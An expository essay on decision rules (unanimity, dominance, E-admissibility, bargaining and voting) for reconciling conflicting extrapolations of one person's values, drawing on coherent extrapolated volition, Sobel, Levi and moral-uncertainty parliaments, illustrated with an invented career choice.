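# Bargaining and voting among the extrapolations of one person's values

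## One person, several extrapolations, and the need for a rule

To extrapolate a person's values is to work out what she would want if she knew more, had thought for longer, or had grown in ways she hopes to grow. Philosophers have long used the idea to explain what is good for someone. A man may reach for a glass of bleach because he thinks it is water, and it would be odd to say that getting what he wants makes him better off. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (Luke Muehlhauser and the pseudonymous crazy88, 2013) traces the idea from Henry Sidgwick in 1874 to John Rawls, John Harsanyi and Peter Railton a century later. All four considered what a better informed and more careful version of the person would want, rather than what the person wants now.

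Reflection could lead one person to more than one set of values. Each set is an extrapolation, meaning one version of what she would value after more knowledge, thought or growth, and two extrapolations may disagree about what to do now. When they do, a helper who wants to act on her developed values needs a rule for handling the conflict. One proposal treats the extrapolations as delegates who bargain or vote on her behalf. Other proposals involve no negotiation. Some let the helper act only where all the extrapolations agree, and others let the helper do anything defensible under at least one of them.

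### Fred and the two boxes

The best-known modern account of extrapolation comes from AI research. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004) is about what a superintelligent machine should aim at on behalf of humankind, but it starts with an example about one person. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is in it. The person helping him knows that it is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is for box A, but his volition is for box B.

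Yudkowsky gives several explanations of why handing Fred box A would not help him. Fred would be disappointed when he opened it, and would predictably look back and wish he had chosen box B. He wanted the box with the diamond all along, and would have named box B had he known the diamond was there. All these tests give the same answer here, and the extrapolation is so short that nobody would ordinarily notice making it. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an encyclopedia entry on the same proposal, gives an even more ordinary example, in which a friend asks for orange juice but the refrigerator holds only lemonade, so you bring the lemonade.

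Supplying missing facts is the easiest kind of extrapolation. Arbital lists two others: considering more arguments, and knowing oneself better (with some added self-control). In Yudkowsky's example of self-knowledge, a darker version of Fred has decided to kill a man called Steve. Fred says that Steve is a danger to others, but in fact he simply hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If one extrapolates that hope, the later Fred is horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. This extrapolation goes well beyond correcting a guess about a box, because it changes what Fred wants on the basis of something else he wants.

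Muehlhauser and crazy88 clarify that an extrapolated person is whatever the actual person would become through some specified process, and so can have faults, unlike an idealized person, who is perfect by definition. They add that the desires that matter are the improved version's desires for the actual person, which may differ from its desires for itself. For example, someone who wants to see a film should look up the showing times, even though a fully informed version of her would not need to.

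### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky describes how an extrapolation can go badly with three quantities, which he says he made up for the purpose and expects to replace. Spread is how unpredictable a person's extrapolated wishes are because several outcomes are probable. Muddle is self-contradiction, as in someone who would not want a banana if he got one but would complain if he did not get one. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as he is now. It ranges from wishes he would accept on hearing them to wishes he would find incomprehensible.

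Spread is what creates several extrapolations. Suppose Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, and someone asks him how to program a benevolent AI. To answer, he would need years of education and would have to settle moral questions he does not yet know how to ask. Yudkowsky expects different possible histories of Fred to end in different programs. Each later Fred has his own ranking of what should happen, and nothing about the present Fred determines which ranking is his. Growth can narrow the spread as well as widen it. A person torn between Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably choose Australia if she were nicer. But someone unsure what kind of person to become may carry that doubt into hundreds or millions of smaller decisions.

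Time is a second source of disagreement. The philosopher David Sobel argued in 1994 that a person's outlook keeps changing, so her fully informed self at thirty and her fully informed self at sixty may give conflicting advice. Muehlhauser and crazy88 consider the obvious replies to this "too many voices" objection. Treating one moment as authoritative looks arbitrary. The claim that all the voices would agree is substantive and needs an argument. Combining the voices requires a way to trade one off against another, and for this Muehlhauser and crazy88 suggest a parliament of the person's extrapolated versions.

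Recent work on AI has not settled whether to expect one endpoint or many when a person's values are extrapolated. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) scores the course of a person's interactions with an AI system by how much she would endorse it given her final preferences. This requires a single set of final preferences. If she could have ended up with either of two sets, each might give the same course a different score. *Positive Alignment* (2026) declines to assume that human flourishing can be extrapolated to a coherent endpoint.

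Spread is ambiguous in a way that affects what a rule is for. The person's reflection might end in one particular place that the helper does not know, or both endpoints might be equally hers, with no further fact to decide between them. Yudkowsky's definition does not separate these cases, since it counts outcomes that are random, outcomes that are fixed but unknown, and outcomes too laborious to compute. Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, drew the corresponding distinction for beliefs. An agent with imprecise probabilities is committed to one probability distribution but cannot identify it, while an agent with indeterminate probabilities knows her own commitments and regards more than one distribution as permissible. If we apply this distinction to values, the first condition calls for more investigation, or for weighting each endpoint by its likelihood. The second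 is harder because investigation would not remove the conflict. Levi's framework already allows for the second condition, since it represents an agent's evaluation of her options by a set of permissible utility functions, which may have more than one member.

Where spread was high, Yudkowsky advised leaving options open and waiting for people to decide, with greater caution about "yes" than about "no". Arbital likewise recommends leaving alone whatever the extrapolations don't agree on, such as the choice of pizza toppings. Both recommendations were meant for humankind, and in the pizza case restraint does no harm because the eaters can choose for themselves. For one person facing a deadline, waiting is a choice with consequences, and it may be a bad one according to both of her extrapolations.

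### Utility functions and lotteries

Comparing rules requires some measure of how strongly each extrapolation favours each option. A utility function provides one by assigning numbers to the options, with higher numbers for preferred options. If only the ranking of the options is known, any numbers in the right order will do. Measuring strength of preference also requires lotteries, which select an option by chance with stated probabilities.

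The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains the method, due to Frank Ramsey and later to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, with three holidays. Suppose you prefer Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Imagine a lottery that sends you to Cardiff with probability p and otherwise to Amsterdam, and raise p until you would as soon have the lottery as a certain trip to Bangkok. If that happens at p = 3/4, Bangkok sits three quarters of the way up the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. With Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1,

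u(Bangkok) = (3/4 × 1) + (1/4 × 0) = 3/4.

In the calculation, a lottery's value is its expected utility, which is the sum of each prize's utility multiplied by its probability. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that expected utility can represent a person's preferences whenever those preferences satisfy a short list of conditions.

Other numbers would have worked as well as 0 and 1. If Amsterdam is at 1 and Cardiff is at 5, Bangkok must be at 4, which is again three quarters of the way up. The new function is u′ = 4u + 1. Any function of the form u′ = au + b, with a greater than zero, represents the same preferences as u, so the zero and the unit of a utility function are arbitrary, much as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit.

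Two utility functions therefore have no common scale without a further assumption. Two travellers might give the same answers about the three holidays, and so receive the same numbers, although one would love to go to Cardiff and the other merely dislikes it least. Muehlhauser and crazy88 point out that the same difficulty arises between versions of one person. Their shared past might help, but the lottery method does not use it, because it derives each function entirely from preferences within a single extrapolation. We can therefore say that two extrapolations both prefer one option to another, but adding their utilities is meaningful only if someone can justify a common unit.

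Utility functions also require consistent preferences. Arbital describes a diner who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. No utility function fits her, because the number for onions would have to be higher than itself. One of Arbital's suggestions is to find out what she would ask for once she had learned that her preferences were circular, which amounts to extrapolating a little further. Yudkowsky concedes that human psychology does not run on utility functions and that the formalism will misdescribe actual decisions to some degree. Giving each extrapolation its own utility function therefore assumes that reflection has removed the contradictions within each version of the person and left only the disagreement between them.

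### Nadia's choice

An invented case helps to compare the rules. Nadia's reflection could lead to either of two extrapolations of her values. In E1, she cares most about scholarship, and in E2, she cares most about looking after her home town. Both are a short distance from her present self, in that she would recognize herself in either, and nothing she now believes or wants favours one over the other. She has asked a helper to act for her, and the offers she has received will lapse before she has finished thinking.

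She has three offers, A, B and C. Her present job, S, is the status quo, meaning what happens if nobody changes anything on her behalf.

| Option | Utility for E1 | Utility for E2 |
|---|---|---|
| A: a remote research post | 1 | 0 |
| B: a part-time mix of research and clinic work, first version | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| B: the same mix, second version | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| C: running the family clinic | 0 | 1 |
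| S: her present job | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Only one version of B is available at a time. Each extrapolation rates its least preferred option 0 and its most preferred option 1. The 0.7 in the first version therefore means that E1 is indifferent between the part-time mix and a lottery with a 70 per cent chance of the research post and a 30 per cent chance of the clinic. For E2, 0.7 means indifference between the mix and a lottery with a 70 per cent chance of the clinic and a 30 per cent chance of the research post. The scales alone don't show that E1 would gain as much from A as E2 would from C.

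Each option can be plotted as a point, with its utility for E1 on the horizontal axis and its utility for E2 on the vertical axis. A is at (1, 0) and C is at (0, 1). A lottery between two options lies on the line segment joining them. If the helper chose A with probability p and C otherwise, the expected utilities would be (p, 1 − p), so a fair coin toss would give (0.5, 0.5).

The two versions of B lie on opposite sides of that line. At (0.7, 0.7), the part-time mix is a good compromise, and both extrapolations prefer it to the coin toss. At (0.4, 0.4), it is a poor compromise, and both prefer the coin toss. In either case, both prefer the mix to Nadia's present job. Levi used a pair of cases with the same structure, each with two gambles and a safe option. He set the payoffs so that the safe option fell below the midpoint of the gambles in one case and above it in the other. His coordinates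 were payoffs in two possible states of the world, whereas Nadia's are utilities for two extrapolations.

### Two questions to ask of any rule

The first concerns permissiveness, or how many of the four options open to Nadia's helper the rule allows. If it allows only one, the helper knows what to do. If it allows all four, Nadia's extrapolated values do not narrow the choice, and something else, perhaps the helper's own taste, will decide it.

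The other question is how strongly the rule favours the status quo. Nadia's present job might be one permitted option among several, or it might be the default whenever her extrapolations disagree. Answering one question may not answer the other. A rule that permits only one option looks decisive, but that option could be the job she already has.

The helper would act differently under five kinds of rule. Under the unanimity rule, it would leave Nadia in her present job unless some option is better according to both E1 and E2. The dominance rule, which Levi calls maximality, permits an option unless a single alternative beats it according to both extrapolations. E-admissibility permits an option only if it is best according to at least one utility function in the permissible set, which may include weighted averages of E1 and E2 as well as E1 and E2 themselves. Under bargaining, the helper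 would carry out the deal that E1 and E2 would strike as delegates, given what each would receive if they reached no agreement. Under voting, each delegate would get a share of the votes, and the helper would either take the winning option or draw one by a lottery whose odds match the votes.

Dominance and E-admissibility come from the study of uncertain belief. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues contrast them in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* as rules for an agent who has a set of probabilities instead of the single one that the standard theory assumes. Levi defines both rules in terms of permissible utility functions, so the definitions apply to Nadia without change. Bargaining and voting were designed for separate parties, so to use them for Nadia, the helper must first decide who the delegates are and how much weight each gets.

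## Choosing the delegates and their weights

In the parliament that Muehlhauser and crazy88 briefly describe, a computer would simulate many versions of one person, extrapolating her from various starting times and along different paths of development. Some of those versions would take seats, vote on choices and make trades with one another. The idea adapts the philosopher Nick Bostrom's parliament of moral theories, which he proposed for people who don't know which theory is true. In Nadia's case, one simulation might start from her as she is today and pass through ten years of research, and another might start from her at twenty and pass through ten years of caring for her parents. E1 and E2 would be two of the results.

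The sketch doesn't specify a voting rule or a method for assigning weights. Muehlhauser and crazy88 wanted only to show that at least one way of extrapolating a person survives most of Sobel's objections to ideal-advisor theories, which hold that a person's good is what an improved version of her would advise.

### Sobel's four objections

Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) argues that equating a person's well-being with what she would prefer if fully informed is unworkable. One of its four objections is the "too many voices" problem, in which her informed selves at different ages give conflicting advice.

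Two more of his objections concern amnesia. Sobel holds that nobody can evaluate certain lives without living them, and that living one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias. An advisor choosing among Nadia's possible lives would therefore have to live as a scholar, forget it, live as the manager of a clinic, forget that too, and then recover all the memories at once. Sobel objects that suddenly remembering a life may be very unlike living it, so the advisor could still misjudge. He also objects that the process might drive the advisor insane. Stipulating a sane advisor may not help, because anyone similar enough to Nadia to advise her might go mad.

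Sobel's remaining objection is that the advisor, having known something close to perfection, might conclude that the actual person would be better off dead. She would judge an ordinary life by how far it falls short of what she has known, as we might judge the prospect of living with severe brain damage.

Muehlhauser and crazy88 claim that the parliament escapes the first three objections, but admit that the fourth probably still applies. They argue that ideal-advisor theories try to define what is good for someone and so need a plausible answer in every case, whereas the parliament is only a way of finding out what is good for that person with reasonable accuracy. In *Against utilitarianism*, a summary of Sobel's paper, the pseudonymous writer gwern similarly argues that Sobel's argument fails without the premise that the advisor never errs. Nadia's helper has a deadline and can tolerate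 some error.

### How much the parliament answers

The claim about "too many voices" is only partly right. Voting and trading combine the voices, but the difficulty was how to weigh one against another, and a parliament settles that only after someone has fixed the weights and the voting rule. If E1 holds 51 of 100 seats and the majority decides, Nadia gets the research post. If two of those seats go to E2 instead, she gets the clinic.

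The parliament avoids the amnesia objections because each delegate lives only one life and has nothing to forget. But Sobel's reason for introducing amnesia remains. If some lives can't be evaluated from outside, no delegate can compare her own life with all the others, and Muehlhauser and crazy88 concede that delegates may misjudge the value of parts of their own lives as a result. Such errors would affect the utilities that every later step uses. E1 gives the clinic a utility of 0 without having run it, and measures her 0.7 for the part-time mix from that 0.

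The fourth objection may be weaker than Muehlhauser and crazy88 allow. Yudkowsky, commenting on their article, suggested that the objection depends on judging outcomes as gains or losses from one's own position, with losses counting roughly twice as much as gains. People who judge this way can be led into circular preferences, so the habit would already have to be removed to give the delegate a consistent utility function. The scales in Nadia's example also help, because if a delegate looks down on all four of her options equally, rescaling its scores to run from 0 to 1 removes the disdain. The objection would return if death were one of the options.

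The parliament appealed to Yudkowsky more as a procedure than as an ultimate theory of ethics. Telling a chess programmer to make good moves doesn't help, because the program needs a definition of "good" that it can compute or approximate. He called the parliament "an effective-sounding procedure" for turning several possible volitions, even those of one person, into a coherent output. Nobody could run it, though, without first adding the missing rules.

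Another commenter asked why a parliament should be acceptable within one person when nobody accepts a parliament of separate people as the final answer to comparisons between them. Perhaps the best reply is that a parliament need only give better guidance than the helper could otherwise get. One common argument for a parliament, that separate people are owed a say in decisions that affect them, does not apply within one person. E1 and E2 are models of what Nadia might come to value, so outvoting one of them wrongs nobody, and their weights must be justified by what serves Nadia.

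### Which versions get seats

Muehlhauser and crazy88 concede that if most of the lives a person could live would drive her insane, a parliament drawn at random from those lives might produce "a vote by the mad." Someone therefore has to select the delegates according to some standard.

Sanity isn't enough to qualify an extrapolation for a seat. Yudkowsky points out that a version of him addicted to heroin would think heroin was an excellent idea, but he doesn't consider that a reason to give him heroin. The addicted version knows from experience what that life is like, so experience of a life can't be sufficient either. A more promising standard is to admit only versions that the person would reach through changes she now approves of, as Fred approves of becoming someone who hates nobody. If this standard were so strict that present-day Nadia could exclude every version that disagreed with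 her, the parliament could never correct her. And if she is torn about which changes to approve, the dispute among her extrapolations becomes a dispute about which of them get seats. E1 and E2 avoid this problem because, by stipulation, Nadia would recognize herself in both.

Muehlhauser and crazy88 also raise the concern that accurate simulations of people might themselves be moral agents to whom we would have obligations. Yudkowsky answers that the models had better be abstract. The calculations for Nadia need only two short lists of utilities, although someone would still have to determine the numbers.

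### Whether extrapolation leaves anything to vote on

Arguably, a finished extrapolation leaves no conflict for delegates to settle. Extrapolating someone's values includes showing her where they conflict and finding out how she would resolve the conflicts. Suppose she likes "heat" in her food and has never distinguished spiciness from temperature. Once she learns the difference, she might value either, both or neither, or divide her concern between them in some proportion. A designer who gave that decision to a parliament would be taking it away from her.

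The argument works if Nadia's reflection has a single stable end point, but it may have several. She might spend a year in the archives before thinking hard about her family, or the other way round. Each order could lead her to a different settled view, from which she could approve of the order she had followed. Asking the reflective Nadia how to resolve the conflict would then produce two answers. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that he had never claimed that extrapolating human morality gives a single outcome. His advice to leave options open is no use to Nadia's helper, because her offers will lapse.

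So extrapolation should go as far as it can before the delegates are chosen. It also matters whether the parliament is part of the extrapolation or acts on its results. Muehlhauser and crazy88 make it part of the extrapolation, because the outcome of the voting and trading is supposed to reveal the person's extrapolated volition. If the delegates settled on the part-time mix, we would conclude that Nadia's developed values favour it. If the parliament instead acted on finished extrapolations, we could conclude only that the helper should choose the mix, given that E1 still thinks the research post is best and E2 still thinks the clinic is best.

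The weaker conclusion is easier to defend. If negotiation is part of the extrapolation, the negotiating rules help determine what Nadia values. If she is unsure which rules to trust, she cannot settle that by a vote, because she would already need a voting rule. When the parliament acts on finished extrapolations, a poor choice of rule may lead to a poor action, but it does not change the account of her values. In 2010, Nick Tarleton suggested the same order for groups, in which each person is fully extrapolated before the extrapolated people negotiate. The rest of this comparison applies the rules to E1 and E2 as finished extrapolations.

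### What a weight can mean

In the literature on moral uncertainty, weights are credences (degrees of belief between 0 and 1). In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) give each moral theory delegates in proportion to a person's credence in it, in the simplest case one delegate per percentage point. For Nadia, the weight of E1 would be the helper's credence that her reflection would end there. If the evidence made E1 twice as likely as E2, the weights would be 2/3 and 1/3.

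This works when Nadia's reflection would end in one place and the helper doesn't know which, but it fails when both end points are equally hers. Bostrom, in the summary of his parliament reproduced in *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, assigns probabilities to "mutually exclusive" theories, of which at most one can be true. But two extrapolations can both be defensible developments of one person. The helper might be certain that E1 and E2 are both defensible, and two credences of 1 can't serve as weights that sum to 1.

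Another possibility is to simulate many paths and weight each extrapolation by how often it appears. *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2025) takes a similar approach to groups, mostly treating the credence in a moral theory as the share of people who support it, though it notes that credence can also express one person's confidence. For simulated paths, the shares depend on the choice of sample. Suppose 80 per cent of paths starting from Nadia at twenty-five end in E1, against 30 per cent of those starting at thirty-five. With 600 paths from the earlier age and 400 from the later, E1 appears 480 + 120 = 600 times in 1,000 and gets a weight of 0.6. With 400 from the earlier age and 600 from the later, it appears 320 + 180 = 500 times and gets 0.5, although nothing about Nadia has changed. An outlook may also appear often only because it is easy to fall into, as an addiction is.

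The helper could instead default to giving every extrapolation an equal share. Nadia's E1 and E2 would then each get 1/2, which seems reasonable because nothing she now believes or wants favours either. But the size of each share depends on how many extrapolations there are, and that number can be arbitrary.

### Near-copies

Suppose a more detailed simulation splits E1 into ten variants that differ only in which century Nadia would like to study. All ten want the research post, and their utilities for the other options are almost identical. E2 remains a single delegate.

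| Arrangement | Combined weight of the E1 variants | Weight of E2 |
|---|---|---|
| E1 undivided, equal shares | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Ten variants of E1, equal shares for all eleven delegates | 10/11, about 0.91 | 1/11, about 0.09 |
| Ten variants of E1 dividing its original half | 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 | 0.5 |

If every delegate gets an equal share, the even split becomes an overwhelming majority for the research post, although the simulation has produced no new information relevant to Nadia's choice. If E1's original weight is divided among its variants, the split stays even.

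*Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit* describes how someone could deliberately exploit this problem in a group of people. A machine is about to extrapolate humanity's values, giving every person equal weight, so he uploads his mind and makes a trillion copies. He gives each copy a unique experience in case identical copies would count as one person. Everyone else together is left with less than 1 per cent of the weight. One reader suggested an innocent version, in which the machine counts people while a scientist has temporarily copied himself into trillions of branches to work on a problem. This version is closer to the one-person case, because a simulation could explore some of Nadia's futures in finer detail than others without anyone cheating.

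The helper could merge the near-copies before counting them, but it would need a threshold for how similar two extrapolations must be to count as one. In a series of variants, each could differ only slightly from the next while the first and last differ a great deal. Weighting extrapolations by credence requires no such threshold, because the probability that Nadia would end up in some variant of E1 is the sum of the variants' probabilities, however finely the helper divides them.

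Even when the weight is divided correctly, a decision rule can go wrong by ignoring the combined weight of similar theories. In an example from Newberry and Ord, someone has 10 per cent credence in egoism and 90 per cent in utilitarianism, spread evenly over ten varieties. If she follows the single most credible theory, she will act as an egoist, because each variety of utilitarianism has only 9 per cent. Under this rule a theory loses influence when it is split into varieties, whereas under equal shares it gains influence.

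Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) show in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* that the weighted Nash bargaining solution avoids both errors for identical copies. It raises each delegate's gain x to the power of her weight and multiplies the results. Ten identical delegates, each with weight 0.05, together contribute (x^0.05)^10 = x^0.5, the same as one delegate with weight 0.5.

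Their result does not cover copies that differ slightly, but in this example slight differences barely change the product. E1 values the first version of the part-time mix at 0.7, and we assume that failure to agree would leave every delegate at 0. If five variants value the mix at 0.68 and five at 0.72, they contribute about 0.8365 to the product, compared with 0.8367 for the undivided E1. But if even one variant gained nothing from the mix, the whole product would be zero, because zero raised to any positive power is zero.

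### Weights that change with the option

E1 has never run a clinic, which may be a reason to give her less weight on the clinic than on the research post. Szabo and Modgil study such adjustments for AI systems. In their example, a firefighting robot in a burning hospital can save either a stock of scarce insulin or an unconscious patient. The robot starts with a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in deontology, which judges acts by rules of duty. It has little time to work out how long the insulin will stay scarce, so Szabo and Modgil multiply utilitarianism's credence by 0.1 when the robot evaluates the room with the insulin. Rescaled to sum to 1, the weights for that room are about 0.13 for utilitarianism and 0.87 for deontology. For the patient's room, they remain 0.6 and 0.4.

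Szabo and Modgil prove that such adjustments can make a weighted average reject an option that every theory prefers. In a second version of the example, with two varieties of utilitarianism, one values saving the insulin at 1 and saving the patient at 0, and the other values them at 4 and 3. Both prefer the insulin. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4 for the insulin and 0.13 and 0.87 for the patient, the totals are

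insulin: (0.6 × 1) + (0.4 × 4) = 2.2

patient: (0.13 × 0) + (0.87 × 3) = 2.61.

The robot saves the patient. Szabo and Modgil don't think this is necessarily a fault. They compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every subgroup reverses in the combined figures.

This would be a serious fault in Nadia's case, because it is hard to see on whose behalf the helper would choose an option that both her extrapolations like less than another. Doubts about lives that E1 has not lived can instead be included in E1's utilities, by averaging over how good the clinic might turn out to be. E1's weight can then stay the same for every option. If every delegate prefers one option to another, a weighted average with fixed weights never ranks it lower.

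## Rules without bargaining: unanimity, dominance and E-admissibility

Unanimity, dominance and E-admissibility give neither E1 nor E2 a share of the decision, so Nadia's helper can apply them without settling the delegates' weights. Write u1(x) for the utility of option x to E1 and u2(x) for its utility to E2. The rules are then:

- **Unanimity rule:** leave the status quo s for x only if u1(x) > u1(s) and u2(x) > u2(s). If no option passes, stay with s.
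- **Dominance rule:** permit x unless some single option y has both u1(y) > u1(x) and u2(y) > u2(x).
- **E-admissibility:** permit x only if at least one function u in the permissible set has u(x) ≥ u(y) for every option y on offer.

Which options are E-admissible depends on what the permissible set contains. The set might contain only u1 and u2. If it is convex, it also contains every weighted average αu1 + (1 − α)u2, with α from 0 to 1. The helper considers every value of α and never has to pick one, so α is not a delegate's weight.

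### Nadia's options under each rule

Only the part-time mix, B, qualifies under unanimity, because both extrapolations prefer either version of it to Nadia's present job, S. The research post fails because E2 rates it 0, and the clinic fails because E1 rates it 0.

Dominance excludes only the present job, which B beats for both extrapolations. Nothing beats A, since no option is better for E1, and nothing beats C, since no option is better for E2. B also remains, because A is worse than B for E2 and C is worse than B for E1.

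E-admissibility permits A and C if only u1 and u2 count, because each is one extrapolation's favourite. If the averages count too, A scores α, C scores 1 − α, and the first version of B scores 0.7 whatever α is, so B is best when α lies between 0.3 and 0.7. The second version of B scores 0.4 and is never best, because the larger of α and 1 − α is always at least 0.5.

| Rule | B worth 0.7 | B worth 0.4 | B not on offer |
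|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | B | B | S |
| Dominance | A, B, C | A, B, C | A, C, S |
| E-admissibility, E1 and E2 only | A, C | A, C | A, C |
| E-admissibility, with averages | A, B, C | A, C | A, C |

The last column shows that the rules treat the status quo differently. If nobody offers Nadia the part-time mix, unanimity keeps her in her present job, even though each extrapolation much prefers some other option. Truman Bewley's inertia assumption gives the status quo a similar privilege in the theory of uncertain belief. Dominance alone does not favor her present job but cannot exclude it, while E-admissibility excludes it.

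Another weakness of unanimity is that it compares each option only with the status quo. If the helper can toss a coin, unanimity permits both the second version of B and a fair toss between A and C, even though both extrapolations prefer the toss. A helper who adopts unanimity should at least apply dominance to the options it permits.

### George and Tony

Levi (2006), in *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best*, argues that a rational agent may not choose a compromise like the second version of B. In his example, two leaders, George and Tony, must agree on one policy for the Iraq War. George ranks staying the course first, a phased withdrawal second, and cutting and running last. Tony ranks them in the opposite order. Tony is the junior partner, but George cannot ignore him.

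The two men used to agree completely. They still agree about how good each possible outcome would be, but Tony has become pessimistic about what staying the course would achieve. This change in his probabilities has changed the expected utility he assigns to each policy.

Levi advises the two to retreat to the opinions they still share and suspend judgement about the rest. Further inquiry might settle the dispute, but he is interested in decisions that must be made before it does. In the meantime, both expected utility functions are permissible to maximize. If they are the only permissible ones, George and Tony may stay the course or cut and run, but may not choose the phased withdrawal, because neither function ranks it first.

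If the weighted averages are permissible too, the answer depends on how good the compromise is. Levi gives each man's favourite policy a value of 1 and his least favourite a value of 0. The phased withdrawal is worth x to George and y to Tony. Levi calls it second worst when x and y are both below 0.5, meaning each man rates it closer to his worst option than to his best. Any weighted average of x and y is then below 0.5, while one of the other two policies always scores at least 0.5, so the phased withdrawal never ranks first. Levi concludes that the two men must choose one of the extremes.

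He calls the compromise second best when x and y are both at least 0.5. With α = 0.5, each extreme policy scores 0.5 and the phased withdrawal scores at least as much, so all three policies are permissible. Nadia's part-time mix is second best at 0.7 and second worst at 0.4.

Once all averages count, an intermediate option is E-admissible if and only if its values to George and Tony sum to at least 1, which means that it lies on or above the line joining the two extremes. Levi also claims that such an option fails to be E-admissible if and only if it is second worst, which is not quite right. Suppose the phased withdrawal is worth 0.2 to George and 0.6 to Tony, a sum of 0.8. It is not second worst, because Tony rates it above 0.5. But it scores at least as well as staying the course only when α is below about 0.43, and at least as well as cutting and running only when α is above about 0.67,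 so no value of α makes it E-admissible. Both men would prefer a lottery with a 30 per cent chance of staying the course and a 70 per cent chance of cutting and running, which is worth 0.3 to George and 0.7 to Tony.

### From two leaders to one person

George and Tony are separate people who disagree about probabilities, whereas Nadia's extrapolations are versions of one person and disagree about values. Neither difference undermines the argument. In *Conflict and Social Agency*, Levi (1982) holds that the same standards of rational choice apply to persons and groups. He questions the assumption that a rational agent must resolve every conflict of values before choosing, which he finds in Kenneth Arrow's theory of social choice and in most moral philosophy. In *Hard Choices*, Levi (1986) develops the alternative, in which an agent whose values still conflict needs an admissible option, not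 an optimal one.

The 2006 article also applies E-admissibility to an agent who knows exactly what each option would lead to, so the helper doesn't have to treat E1 and E2 as competing forecasts.

### Whether the averages should count

The first version of B is E-admissible only if the averages count, so the helper needs a reason to include them. Levi's main argument is that wherever E1 and E2 agree about two options or two lotteries, every weighted average of their utility functions agrees with them, and that only the averages have this property. To exclude an average, the helper would need a reason beyond what the two extrapolations agree on. Levi also presents convexity as a kind of open-mindedness, since it stops an agent from ruling out evaluations too early.

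One might object that no version of Nadia holds the averaged values, since E1 would choose the research post, E2 would choose the clinic, and no extrapolation ranks the mix first. Levi's account of permissibility suggests a reply. Levi argues that probability and utility functions are neither true nor false, so suspending judgement between two of them leaves room for others, whereas someone who suspends judgement between two hypotheses and is sure that exactly one is true has no third candidate. The agent also cannot assign a probability to each function and remain undecided. If George gave 60 per cent to his own distribution and 40 per cent to Tony's, he would be committed to a single new distribution, the 60–40 average.

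This reply suits the case in which both endpoints are equally Nadia's. If her reflection would instead end in one place that the helper does not know, E1 and E2 are more like the two hypotheses, and the average is not a candidate for her final values. But if the two utility functions share a unit, the average with coefficient α still gives the expected value of each option for a helper whose credence in E1 is α. The mix may then be the best choice under uncertainty even though Nadia would not choose it at either endpoint.

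Nadia's example gives no common unit for averaging, but the choice of unit doesn't affect which options are E-admissible, because every average counts. Suppose we double all of E1's numbers, so that A is worth 2 to E1 and the first version of B is worth 1.4. B is now best when α is between about 0.18 and 0.54, instead of between 0.3 and 0.7. B is still best for some values of α, so it is still E-admissible. In general, changing the unit only changes which value of α produces a given ranking.

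The helper loses this protection if it restricts α. If it considers only values from 0.45 to 0.55, on the grounds that E1 and E2 matter about equally, the first version of B becomes the only E-admissible option. If E1's numbers are doubled, the research post scores 1.1 at α = 0.55, compared with 1.085 for the mix, so the research post becomes permissible as well. A narrow range leaves fewer permissible options, but it depends on a common unit that someone would have to justify.

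### When beliefs and values both differ

Teddy Seidenfeld, Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish raised a technical objection to convexity in 1989. They considered two agents who disagree about both probabilities and utilities. Each agent's expected utility function combines one probability function with one utility function, but the average of the two expected utility functions cannot generally be produced by any single pair. In Levi's account of their theorem, if a compromise must preserve every preference the agents share, then no compromise that gives some influence to both agents' expected utilities is permissible.

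Levi accepts the theorem but denies that it counts against convexity as he applies it. He requires the set of probabilities and the set of utility functions each to be convex, and then allows every pairing of a permissible probability with a permissible utility. George and Tony would have to consider George's probabilities with Tony's values and Tony's with George's, as well as the two original pairs. Levi argues that probabilities should depend on evidence, so a new disagreement about values is no reason to change the set of permissible probabilities. Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish start from expected utilities and do not think belief and value can be separated so freely.

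A drawback of Levi's solution is that its extra pairings can break a unanimous preference. Suppose Nadia could move to a town that will get either a research institute or a hospital. E1 puts the chance of the institute at 0.8, and values the move at 1 if the institute comes and at −1 if the hospital does. E2 puts the chance of the hospital at 0.8 and has the opposite values. Staying put is worth 0 to both. The move has an expected value of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 for each, so both favour it. But pairing E1's probabilities with E2's values gives the move an expected value of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so under that pairing staying put is better.

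That may be the right result, because E1 and E2 agree on the move only because they disagree about the facts. Nadia's helper can avoid the problem more simply by using one set of probabilities, based on the best evidence available, for both extrapolations. Extrapolation is supposed to correct factual mistakes before the helper has to deal with any conflict of values. The extrapolations then differ only in their utilities, and the theorem does not apply.

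### Is dominance enough?

Amartya Sen, Hans Herzberger and the statistician Peter Walley regard dominance as a sufficient test. On their view, the helper may choose the part-time mix at 0.4 as well as at 0.7, because no other single offer is better for both extrapolations.

One consideration in favour of dominance is that it always satisfies Sen's condition γ, which requires an option that is permissible in each of several menus to remain permissible when the menus are combined. E-admissibility can violate γ. Suppose B is worth 0.4. B is E-admissible when the helper chooses between A and B, because it is better for E2, and when the helper chooses between B and C, because it is better for E1. But when all three are on offer, B is no longer E-admissible.

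Levi considers this neither a virtue nor a vice. B drops out because it beats A only if α is below 0.4 and beats C only if α is above 0.6. When B is paired with either A or C alone, the helper can favour B on some view of how much E1 matters. When all three options are available, choosing B would require holding two incompatible views of how much E1 matters.

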